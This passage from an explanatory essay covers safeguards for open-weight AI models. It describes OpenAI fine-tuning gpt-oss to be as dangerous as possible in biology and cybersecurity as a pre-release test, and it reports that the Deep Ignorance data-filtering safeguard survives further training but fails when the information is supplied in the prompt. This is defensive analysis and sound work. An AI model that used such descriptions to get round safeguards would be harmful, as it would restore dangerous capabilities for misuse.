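Makers can also test a model before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in August 2025. It tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity by fine-tuning it. The result was still weaker than o3, OpenAI's closed model, and OpenAI judged that it added little to what other open models could already do. This supports the release, but OpenAI compared it with models available at the time. In general ability, models that fit on a 24 GB card passed o3 within about a year.

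A safeguard that still works after people download a model would help more than any hardware limit. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, small enough for an 8 GB card at 4 bits. The safeguard held up through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on such text, far more than earlier safeguards. But the models could still use the information when someone put it in the prompt, and developers have to filter the data before training begins.

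The memory shortage has made graphics cards scarcer without making anyone much safer. Most students and hobbyists cannot afford a $5,600 card, but it is a minor expense for a criminal group, which can also rent one by the hour.
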